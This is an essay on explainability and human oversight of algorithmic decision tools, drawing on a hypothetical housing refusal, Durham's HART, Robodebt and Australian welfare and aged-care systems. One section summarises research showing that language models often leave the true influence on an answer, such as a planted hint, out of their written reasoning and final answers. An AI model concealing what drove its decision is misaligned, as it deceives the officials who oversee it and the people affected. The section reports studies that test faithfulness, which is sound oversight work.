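The second premise is true if read loosely but doubtful if read strictly. Officials may not need to understand a model's internal calculations. If they add the four missing visits, run the model again and get an 8, they can tell Calder something true and useful about her refusal.

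The premise about opaque tools holds only where the tool replaces human judgement. An officer who treats the score as one consideration among several can state his own reasons. An institution can also be unable to explain a result from a simple tool, if nobody recorded which version of the points table was in force. A ban on complex models would not solve that problem.

#### Human reasoning is opaque too

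Critics of the thesis can point out that nobody can observe an official's reasoning directly either. For example, in one state agency, the offices that had missed the official training told the SSA Office of the Inspector General that most of their examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards, so the explanations didn't always contain the whole rationale. A judge would have read an orderly five-step analysis that some examiners had written to fit a decision they had already made.

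A defender of the thesis can answer that people can at least question an official. A senior officer can ask a colleague why Calder's hospital letter didn't count, and the colleague may have to change the decision if they can't give a good answer. But people also give sincere explanations that are wrong. One advantage of software is that officials can run the same file twice with a single fact changed, which they can't do with a colleague who remembers the file.

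The objection is valid against anyone who holds software to a standard that no official meets. But it doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, which the untrained examiners also failed to fulfil. A shared tool can also repeat the same flaw in every case, as Consult did with its themes.

#### Accuracy may matter more

Suppose an opaque tool picks the right applicant 90 times out of 100 and a readable tool does so 85 times. If the town chooses the readable tool, five people who need a flat go without so that others can have better explanations, which is hard to defend to those five.

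The objection is strongest in medicine. Barot cites a 2024 study in which Jin and colleagues examined a model that diagnosed clinical cases from images. The model was sometimes more accurate than doctors, but it often misunderstood the images and gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis. Many patients would rather have the right diagnosis with a bad explanation than the wrong diagnosis with a good one.

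However, the choice may not arise. Foryciarz and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that the supposed superiority of models people can't interpret is often false. Accuracy also means agreement with whatever the developers chose to predict, which for the American hospital tool was cost. With a diagnosis, later tests often show who was right. No later test will show whether Calder deserved the flat more than her neighbour did, so in her case the reasons are a large part of what there is to check. (Whether explanations help reviewers to catch errors is an empirical question, and the thesis doesn't depend on the answer.)

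### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

The most awkward objection is that the explanations themselves may be wrong. When a model is too complex to read, developers can produce a local explanation, which names the inputs that most influenced one particular result. Foryciarz and colleagues note that these explanations typically only approximate the model's process. If the approximation is wrong in Calder's case, she may spend her 21 days disputing a fact that made no difference to the result.

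Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make their decisions less opaque. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it accurately represents what led the model to its answer. According to a prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a chain of thought can be unfaithful by including something that played no part in the real reasoning or by leaving out something causally important.

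Suppose the town has a language model read Calder's file and recommend a result. Her file contains a colleague's note: "I doubt she qualifies." The model recommends refusal and writes a careful paragraph about her thin medical record. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) would call this reasoning faithful if information from the file reached the answer through that paragraph, and unfaithful if the note influenced the answer by a shortcut that the paragraph doesn't mention.

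#### How often models admit to a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for such shortcuts in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of added hints, such as a suggestion about which answer was right. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the model's answer, he checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, which is roughly what the colleague's note does, so in nearly half of those cases a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

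Young reports that Chen and colleagues found lower rates in 2025: 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The newer figures don't necessarily show progress, because Young tested mostly different models and the rates depend on the scoring method. When he classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Another of Young's results matters more for people like Calder. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the gap may also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, a town that keeps only the final answer loses the text more likely to disclose the influence.

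#### Which steps mattered

Even reasoning that leaves nothing out can mislead a reader about what was important. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of the step is the proportion of restarts from just after it that reached that answer, minus the proportion from just before it.

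In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark had no effect, but the other, which was worded similarly, led it to a wrong sign in a point's position. That remark raised the proportion from about 0.52 to 0.94, so its importance was 0.42.

Du and colleagues then had other language models pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped considerably on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right answers. The judges were language models and the solutions came from small models doing mathematics, so a caseworker reading about a housing claim might do better or worse. Still, the caseworker has little reason to assume that the sentence that looks decisive in a recommendation actually determined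 the outcome.

They also found that a small model was often likely to reach the right answer before it had written anything. With extended reasoning on, its chance of success was above 50% from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. Much of the written reasoning in those responses may have made little difference to the outcome.

#### Testing an explanation

Officials can test a model's reasoning as well as read it. Several 2026 papers describe ways to interfere with the reasoning, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists inserting mistakes and replacing the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that suits casework better. The tester changes the facts that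 the model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies.

In Calder's case, the officer would add the missing hospital visits and run the file again. If the model still recommends refusal, its paragraph about her thin medical record was probably not the real explanation. He should also test the file with only the colleague's note deleted, because changing only the stated reasons can't reveal an unstated one. Two runs on the same file can differ, so he would need to run each version several times.

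Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even when it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. But the findings on unfaithful reasoning rule out the easiest way to satisfy the Explainability Thesis, which is to ask the model for its reasons and paste them into the letter. The officer's test of deleting the note is better, but he can run it only if the town kept the exact file, instructions and version of the model that produced the recommendation.

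## How to tell support for judgement from its replacement

To find out whether a tool supports the judgement of Ruth Calder's housing officer or replaces it, somebody has to look at the conditions he works in and at what would make him decide differently. No log can show whether he judged her case or merely clicked, and neither can the town's rules, since they give him the same powers whether he uses them or not.

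### Scales of automation

Engineers have a standard scale for describing how people and computers share a task. Sheridan and Verplank set out its ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In the revised version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 the computer acts on its own, ignoring the person.

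They also pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool that summarises a family's file for a caseworker automates most of the analysis but does not choose an action.

The levels describe who may act and in what order. Calder's officer works at level 5 because no refusal goes out until he approves it. He would be at level 5 whether he spent an hour on each file or never opened one. Wilson and colleagues note that such scales mostly separate systems by sequence and initiative, and leave out other things that affect oversight, such as how far the person and the machine have the same information.

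The scale comes from undersea work, where someone steering a mechanical arm gets feedback from its sensors and can correct the next movement. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems normally lack this feedback. Calder's officer sends the refusal and may never hear whether she ended up in hospital, so he won't learn from experience how often the score is wrong.

### Quasi-automation and Durham's HART

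Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term quasi-automation for a process in which a person formally decides but in practice only confirms the tool's output. One of his examples is a police officer at a border whose computer suggests that a passenger may be a criminal. In theory the officer can ignore the suggestion. But Wagner cites a figure from the EU's border agency that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would let the computer's lead go. (His evidence for this is conversations with people who know the field, not a count of searches.)

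Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Six are that the person has little time, few qualifications, little support or incomplete information, has to adapt to the system, or hardly ever disagrees with it. The seventh is heavy legal liability. Wagner includes it, even though liability ought to make people careful, because of a suspicion that organisations sometimes put a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

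The EDPS applies Wagner's term to the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Researchers installed HART at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. After an arrest in England, a custody officer decides whether to prosecute the suspect, release them or deal with the offence out of court. HART forecast whether, within two years, the suspect would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a lesser one (moderate) or none (low). It combined 34 facts, mostly about past offending, in 509 decision trees. Each tree produced a forecast, and HART's result was the most common one.

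Suspects whom HART rated as moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution by completing it. Suspects rated as high risk could not join the programme, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*.

The force had good reason not to want officers to follow HART blindly. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, checked it against 14,882 custody cases from 2013 and found 62.8% of its forecasts correct. The force had also decided that missing a dangerous suspect was worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one, so the developers made the model err on the side of "high". In the older cases that they used to build it, only about 49% of the people it rated as high risk went on to commit a serious offence. (Fair Trials, a campaign group, cites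 a later accuracy figure of 53.8% and compares it to flipping a coin. With three categories, pure guessing would be right a third of the time. But calling everybody moderate would have been right in 48.5% of the cases used to build the model, so the figure is still poor.)

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, maintain that HART could only support officers, not replace them, because it used only Durham's own records, while officers often knew of other information, such as from national databases. Of the paper's four authors, Urwin worked for the force and Barnes built the model. The gaps in HART's data are a reason for officers not to defer to it, but they don't show that officers used their own judgement. If a high-risk forecast was enough to rule out Checkpoint, officers had no discretion over the decision that mattered most to those suspects.

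The EDPS writes that officers frequently followed HART's recommendation, but gives no figure. Fair Trials found that Durham's police force used HART to assess 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. The force stopped using HART because of the resources needed to update and oversee it properly. Durham has not released how many of those people it charged or sent to Checkpoint. HART was open to quasi-automation, but we can't tell from the public figures how often this happened.

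### Five tests

A more useful description than a level on a scale would cover five questions about the reviewer:

1. Does the reviewer see the evidence about the case, apart from the tool's output?
2. Does the reviewer have the time and knowledge to assess that evidence?
3. May the reviewer depart from the output?
4. Can the reviewer do so without suffering for it?
5. Would the result change if the reviewer's own reasons changed?

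People easily overlook the need for separate evidence when an output is detailed. A custody officer who reads only "high risk, 400 of 509 trees" has more numbers than one who reads "high risk", but no way to check them. An officer who can also look up the suspect's record in a neighbouring force has separate evidence to compare with the output.

A reviewer's time and knowledge limit what they can do with the evidence. Wagner cites research showing that drivers of partly automated cars take around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. However alert they are, they cannot handle an emergency that leaves them five seconds. A caseworker with 12 minutes to review a file of sixty letters also has too little time.

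Staff often have permission to override a tool but face a penalty for doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a category. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged changes and others prohibited them, because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser whose manager only discouraged changes still had permission to make them, but would be penalised for doing so.

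The penalty for overriding a tool can be subtle. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, notes that when an organisation treats the algorithm as responsible for a decision, departing from it becomes risky for the reviewer. If Calder's officer follows a wrong score, he has still followed procedure, but if he overrides the score and is wrong, the mistake is his.

Even with all these conditions in place, the officer might still click "confirm" without reading, so the question about changed reasons is also needed. Suppose the score were still 6 but the file had contained the hospital's letter about Calder's four emergency visits. The officer's judgement made a difference if he would then have offered her the flat, even though he in fact agreed with the tool, but not if he would still have refused her. Asking the same question also shows that the program settles the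 result for the Polish adviser who thinks hard about every case but whose manager prohibits all changes.

### Four hard cases

A reviewer who always agrees with a tool that is always right is very likely a case of quasi-automation, by Wagner's sign of rare disagreement. But two officers could produce this record in different ways. One reads every file and reaches her own view before finding that the tool agrees, while her colleague never opens a file. She would have objected to a wrong output and he wouldn't, so the tool supports her judgement and replaces his. The difference matters, even though their results are identical, mainly because nobody knows in advance that a tool will always be right, and only she would be of use if it went wrong. Rare disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't be part of the definition.

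An organisation can get rid of rubber-stamping without gaining any human judgement. A reviewer who rolls a die for each case and overrides the tool whenever he gets a six disagrees regularly, as Wagner wants. If the decisions are all yes or no and the tool is right in 95% of them, his roughly 100 overrides in 600 cases would make about 95 right decisions wrong and 5 wrong ones right, reducing the share of correct results from 95% to 80%. The evidence never affects whether he overrides the tool, so this isn't decision support. It isn't quite replacement either, because the die settles the result in a sixth of the cases.

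The third case is a ranking tool that rejects nobody. A recruiter gets 200 applications in ranked order, reads from the top and always finds enough good people before reaching number 100. She reads carefully and often prefers number 30 to number 3, so the tool supports her judgement of applicants in the top half. But it replaces her judgement of applicant 150. Even if he rewrote his application to include exactly the experience she wants, she would never see it unless the tool then ranked him in the top half. The tests therefore have to be applied to each applicant, because a single answer for the whole tool would hide this difference.

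An employer could fairly point out that recruiters have always had to stop reading somewhere. If the recruiter had read applications in order of arrival, whether she reached number 150 would have depended on when it came in. But a low rank suggests to an applicant that he was found worse than the others, which he couldn't conclude if he had lost only because he applied late. The recruiter could also read ten random applications from the lower half each time, which would at least show her whether the ranking places good applicants too low. Wagner describes a similar filter at Facebook, where, according to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain about a post before a moderator saw it.

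The last case is a summary that omits the decisive fact. A caseworker has an hour for each family, full authority and a sympathetic manager. She reads a one-page summary of the sixty letters, thinks about it and refuses the family extra help. The summary left out a letter that would have changed her mind. She passes the test about changed reasons as it stands, because she would have decided differently if given different reasons. She fails the test about evidence because she saw only the tool's output. The tool has replaced her judgement about which facts matter, but not about what follows from them. A colleague's summary could mislead her in the same way. In either case, the remedy is to open the file, at least when the summary points towards a refusal.

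### Why agreement rates prove little

Organisations often know how often their reviewers accept a tool's outputs, because the software records it. This acceptance rate is poor evidence of whether reviewers are using their own judgement. If a tool is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer who works independently will agree with it in 95% of cases, and one who accepts every output without looking will agree in 100%. The gap is only five points, and a more accurate tool would make it smaller.

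Two reviewers with the same agreement rate can also differ greatly. Suppose four officers each review 2,000 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is wrong in 100 of them.

| Officer | Agrees with the tool | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and independent | 95% | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful but fallible | 95% | 60 | 40 | 1,920 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 95% | 5 | 95 | 1,810 |
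| Never looks | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,900 |

Three of the four officers agree with the tool equally often. The random officer does worse than the one who never looks, so a manager who rewarded staff for overriding the tool more often might make the results worse.

An agreement rate is more informative when it can be compared with the rate for the same work done without the tool's influence. Durham has a figure of this kind from 2016, when the force spent several weeks asking custody officers to forecast each suspect's behaviour without showing them HART's forecast. Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts and found that 56.19% matched. The officers gave a high-risk rating to only 10.45% of the suspects whom HART rated as high risk. Urwin suggests that officers preferred the "moderate" rating because they feared a mistake at either extreme.

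These officers were not deferring to HART, since they couldn't see its forecasts. Had officers later agreed with visible forecasts in 95% of similar cases, the forecasts would have changed many of their judgements, but the agreement wouldn't show whether they had learned from HART or just deferred to it. Officers and HART can also disagree often and still be similarly accurate. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was only slightly more accurate overall than the officers in Durham's two-year pilot.

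High agreement is some evidence that a tool has replaced judgement when the people using it know that it is often wrong. HART's forecasts were wrong in more than a third of the 2013 cases, so an officer who accepted 99% of them would have accepted hundreds of errors in every thousand forecasts. The officer couldn't have spotted them all, since nobody can see two years ahead, but one would expect him to doubt more than ten forecasts in a thousand.

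### Planted errors

An organisation can tell the officers in the table apart by planting errors. It takes cases with known answers, gives each a wrong output, and mixes them with the ordinary work. The officer who never looks will catch none of the errors. The one who overrides at random will catch about 5%, and the careful one about 60%, if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

The organisation also has to count how often each officer overrides correct outputs, because somebody who overrode everything would catch every planted error. Subtracting this rate from the percentage of planted errors the officer catches gives a rough measure of judgement. For the perfect officer, the gap is 100 percentage points. The careful officer catches 60% of the errors and overrides 40 of 1,900 correct outputs, or about 2%, so the gap is 58 points. The gap is zero both for the random officer, who overrides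 5% of correct and incorrect outputs alike, and for the officer who never looks.

Planted errors can also test how people use the ranked list and the summary. An employer can put a strong application at number 150 and see whether anyone finds it, or leave a decisive letter out of a summary and see whether the caseworker opens the file.

The method has limits. A few planted errors prove very little: an officer who misses 30% of errors will still catch five out of five about one time in six. With 20 planted errors, the chance of catching them all falls below one in a thousand. Staff who know that a test is running may be more careful than usual, and the organisation must stop each false result before it reaches a real person. The errors also have to be ones that a good reviewer could find. Removing Calder's hospital visits from the score while leaving the letter in her file is a fair test.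 It is much harder to plant an error about whether Calder needs the flat more than her neighbour does, because reasonable officers may disagree about the right answer. (Researchers use planted errors in experiments on automation bias too.)

### Human presence as reassurance

Few organisations publish such tests, and many just announce that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who reads the phrase "human in the loop" to find out what effect the person is meant to have and whether any evidence shows it. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions.

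In 2019 Wagner similarly suggested that Facebook's moderators, who had a few seconds for each post, were there partly to give the impression that people were in charge, and that drivers in self-driving cars were there to reassure the public. He infers these motives from how the systems work. An algorithm chose which cases Facebook's moderators saw, and a driver may need longer to take over than an emergency allows. Facebook could reply that it employed moderators because software couldn't yet do the job, which Wagner accepts as part of the explanation. The questions from Wilson and colleagues are more useful here because answering them doesn't require guessing at motives.

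Their conclusion is a little hasty, because a person may have an effect that nobody has measured. Durham, for example, hid HART's forecasts from its officers and published a comparison with the officers' own, which is real evidence that they could form their own views. But the comparison did not cover decisions to charge or divert people, and the force has released nothing that shows what officers did after seeing a "high" forecast. Officers may have kept their discretion, as promised, but suspects had no way to check. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation, because it has the files and can run the tests.

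### A matter of degree or a clear line

Most of the evidence suggests that the difference between support and replacement is one of degree. Wagner describes nearly all his signs this way. For example, the less time reviewers have, the more likely quasi-automation is. The same person may read files properly in the morning and click through them by late afternoon. A gap of 58 points between errors caught and correct outputs overridden is better than 30 and worse than 80, but there is no threshold in between where support becomes replacement.

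Others think algorithmic tools should be banned from some tasks. Oswald and colleagues, who otherwise favour careful experiments with police algorithms, would exclude the tools from certain decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. Barot points out that French law already excludes judicial decisions based on automated processing. The argument for such bans is that a reviewer's influence can shrink without anyone noticing, and a ban doesn't depend on how attentive a judge is. But a ban on all algorithmic influence also removes good support, such as a tool a judge would have used to catch her own oversight.

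The EDPS proposes a less drastic rule. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system decides by itself and apply effective oversight. Someone must still define "heavily", just as courts must decide whether a human's part in a decision was meaningful.

The two views are compatible. People mature gradually, and the law still sets a voting age. Calder's town could accept that its officers vary and still suspend the use of scores in refusals whenever they catch fewer than, say, 80% of planted errors. The planted errors would measure how well the officers check, but the councillors would have to choose the threshold themselves, by weighing the harm of a wrong refusal against the harm of slower decisions.

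## How officials lost their discretion in three Australian benefit systems

Ruth Calder's housing officer is allowed to override her score, whether or not he ever does. Officials in three Australian benefit systems had less choice. Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme, sent people debt notices that nobody had checked. Software that enforces jobseekers' duties kept cancelling payments automatically after the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel them. Since November 2025, the assessors who visit older people at home have had to accept the level of funding that an algorithm calculates. All three programs are far simpler than a language model.

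### Averaged income in Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, while the tax office holds a yearly figure. Robodebt compared the two by dividing the yearly figure by 26. The scheme began as a proposal that Cabinet approved for the 2015–16 Budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated the conduct of people involved in it.

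Take a woman who earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when she claims a benefit. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. To see how this becomes a debt, suppose that the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums short.)

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight out of work |
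|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit on averaged income | A$150 | A$150 |

She received 13 × 600 = A$7,800 while she was out of work and was entitled to all of it. On the averaged figures she was entitled to only 13 × 150 = A$1,950, so she appears to owe A$5,850. If she had stayed on the benefit all year and reported every dollar, she would have received the same A$7,800, but averaging would have allowed her only 26 × 150 = A$3,900, still leaving a false debt of A$3,900.

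Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same wage every fortnight. It produces errors for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

An official with the woman's payslips would have spotted the mistake in minutes. But Robodebt automated the whole process, from matching the data to issuing the debt notice, as Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, said in iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

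The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 and found the scheme unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the commission's conclusion that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm. The commission also drew wider lessons about careless design, suppressed concerns and a failure to consider how the technology would affect people.

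"A key factor" seems the right strength for the claim. A clerk told to divide by 26 would have produced the same false debts, but more slowly. Officials would have helped only if they had been allowed to ask for the payslips and drop the debt when the payslips explained the difference.

The government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Services Australia, the welfare agency, later said it would reduce the outstanding debts to zero, according to an Ombudsman's report quoted in Barnold Law (2021).

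### A discretion that never reached the software

The Targeted Compliance Framework monitors whether people on unemployment payments attend appointments with their job provider and look for work. Those who don't can lose their payments. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials the discretion to decide against cancelling a payment. The agencies did not build this choice into the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically.

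In August 2025 Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that 964 automatic payment cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 were unlawful, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, puts the number at more than 1,000. The scheme affected far fewer people than a national debt programme would, but Anderson thought the effect on vulnerable jobseekers might have been catastrophic.

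Suppose the software correctly recorded that a man had missed several appointments, which he missed because his daughter was in hospital. Under the old law that could be enough to cancel his payments, but the new law required an official to consider whether he should lose his income, and nobody did. The cancellation was therefore unlawful, even though the record was accurate and even if a careful official would have made the same decision.

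This makes it hard to put things right afterwards. Some of the people affected would probably have lost their payments anyway, but nobody can now say which ones, because nobody made the decision at the time. Anderson later found that the agencies' approach to compensation was not fair or reasonable, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds employment provider oversight ineffective and remediation unfair*.

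An agency could catch this kind of error by checking that, wherever the law says an official "may" do something, the software has a screen where the official chooses whether to do it. If there is no such screen, the software has made the action mandatory.

### How the home care tool sets a level of funding

Support at Home, a programme that pays for help so that older people can stay in their own homes, started on 1 November 2025. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* explains that before then, clinical assessors gathered information about each person and used their own judgement to approve a package of care. Now an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines the level of care.

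There are eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an expert critique from April 2026, calculates that an error of one level changes a person's funding by between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. (The article labels some of these sums as US dollars, evidently by mistake.)

According to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an assessor interviews the older person and fills in answers to the tool's questions. The tool contains 11 clinically validated instruments, including mobility and memory tests and a depression scale, and the assessor uses those relevant to the case.

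The algorithm then considers the answers in three layers, first what the person can and can't do, then how well their current arrangements meet their needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar needs. The result is a level of support or a finding that the person doesn't qualify for ongoing help at home. A second official, the assessment delegate, has the legal power to issue the decision. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person should get a place in the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

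The legal rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third, which are formulas whose weights come from past cases. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may well have been true for anyone who had the equations. People outside the department didn't have them, so the tool was opaque to them because of secrecy, not complexity.

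### What an assessor may change

The department issued a new edition of its assessment manual for the day the programme began. The manual let assessors override the tool's outcome to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They could not override it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

Officials prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. If the tool recommended level 5, the assessor had to accept it, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 allowed nothing else. In one prepared answer, the department said assessors couldn't override the outcome for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments within the tool. Officials began another prepared question by conceding that the department was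 removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgement.

The software still had an override function. Assessors who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and take up any that broke the guidance with the assessor's organisation, at first through "a supportive and educational approach". Home care assessors cannot change the result because the law, as the department reads it, forbids the choice that the software offers. In the jobseekers' case, officials could not change the result because the software lacked a choice that the law gave them.

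Under the five tests for decision support, the assessor has the evidence and the knowledge but no permission to depart from the tool's output. The tool has therefore replaced her judgement about how much support a person should get. She still uses her judgement about the person's condition when she answers the tool's questions, so two assessors may well rate the same man's memory differently and place him at different levels of support.

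An assessor who disagrees with the level can't change it, but she can learn which answers lead to a higher one and describe the next client's situation as slightly worse than it is. A ban on overrides may therefore make some discretion harder to detect, because an exaggerated answer looks like any other, whereas a formal override comes with a reason that somebody can read later. The delegate's check of the answers against the assessor's notes gives some protection, provided the notes aren't exaggerated too.

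Australia's disability insurance scheme shows that software can propose a budget without determining the final amount. According to iTnews, the scheme's software generated a typical support package from a person's age, disability and level of function, but staff could modify the package if it didn't meet the person's needs, and a delegate had to approve the plan.

### What the trial tested

The department mainly responded to doubts about the algorithm by saying that it rests on data from over 22,000 assessments. These assessments come from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released documents.

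Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were complete and reliable enough to build a classification system, but did not review the models that the department was building with them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. The firm considered it prudent to run such systems this way for a period before using them in full. It wrote that the possibility of a human still making the final funding decision was an important consideration in its review. Whether the system would work well enough to remove that human was "out of scope". It also urged the department to validate the data further before acting on the review.

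The review is not evidence for or against the decision to remove the override, because the reviewers expressly left that question to someone else.

The figure of 22,000 also overstates how much evidence the trial collected about some needs. Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3% of assessments, or fewer than about 660 people for each. They rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Taylor Fry thought the three scales were probably used so little because few participants met the criteria for them. Even if that is right, the trial collected far less data on these problems than on walking or washing.

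The Hindustan Times article raises a deeper problem with the evidence. Ideally, researchers would first record what care older people with different needs require, then check which services produced good results for them. The tool's developers instead had experts estimate how much support people would need based on their answers. This is a reasonable start, but there is no publicly available evidence that anyone has checked the estimates against what happened to people afterwards.

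The same article warns that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and that these errors compound. They can compound if a correct level depends on every result. With 11 independent yes-or-no results, each right 95% of the time, all 11 would be right in only about 57% of cases. But assessors seldom need all the instruments, one wrong answer doesn't always move a person to another level, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel when an algorithm adds scores together. We therefore can't work out from the instruments' error rates alone how often the final level is wrong.

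### The government's case for consistency

Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the tool on the radio in June 2026. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he argues that people still do every assessment and that only the application of the rules is automatic. He calls the assessment the "subjective piece" and says the rules must be the same for everyone, wherever they live and whichever organisation assesses them. He also says that some people waited 10 months for an assessment under the old system, and that the median wait is now consistently under a month.

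Shorter waits are a benefit, but the ban on overrides can explain little of the reduction. The assessor has already visited by the time she would override anything, and writing down a reason for choosing a different level would take her minutes. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Comparing that average with a median wouldn't measure the improvement, because a few very long waits can raise an average well above the median.

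Rae's argument about equal treatment is stronger. An assessor who has spent two hours in someone's home may be generous with public money, and she never meets the people further down the queue. If some assessors were more generous than others, people with similar needs would get different levels of support. The department has also said that funding for aged care is limited, although Rae denied that the algorithm was meant to save money.

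A rule can apply to the whole country and still leave room for judgement. It could, for example, let any delegate depart from the calculated level on stated clinical grounds, with a record of the reasons. The disagreement is about whether such departures would correct more unfairness than they introduced, and nobody can answer that without knowing how often the calculated level is wrong.

Motor neurone disease, which is incurable and can disable people very quickly, shows why it is difficult to rely on fixed rules alone. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite great needs, complained to Anderson's office. The charity MND Australia had been pressing for a wider inquiry since April. In June the government announced a temporary priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease,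 and Rae ordered a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities.

A new rule like this has an advantage over discretion because it helps every patient with the disease, including those whose assessor would never have asked for an exception. But this one came seven months after the programme began, and it does not help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

### Why appeals can't show how often the tool is wrong

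Someone who disagrees with the level has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. About 800 people had done so by April 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. In June, Rae said that people had requested reviews of about half of one per cent of assessments. He said assessors had completed over 130,000 assessments in the March quarter, but did not say how many reviews led to a different level.

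Even a full count of the outcomes would be a poor guide to the tool's accuracy, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. People who got too much funding have no reason to complain, and those who got too little may be too ill to write a letter, have no relative to help, or not know which answer led to their level. People who write within 28 days probably have more support, or a more obvious mistake to report, than those who don't.

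Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 people and sets the funding level too low for 1,000, too high for another 1,000, and correctly for the other 8,000. Only 40 of the people with too little funding ask for a review, along with 10 people whose level was correct. These 50 requests amount to 0.5% of assessments, and if the reviewers judge every case correctly, 80% of the requests succeed.

Now suppose only 40 of the tool's 10,000 results are wrong, all of them too low, and all 40 people affected appeal along with 10 others. The department would again see 0.5% of people appealing and 80% of them succeeding, even though the tool is wrong in 0.4% of cases here and 20% in the first example.

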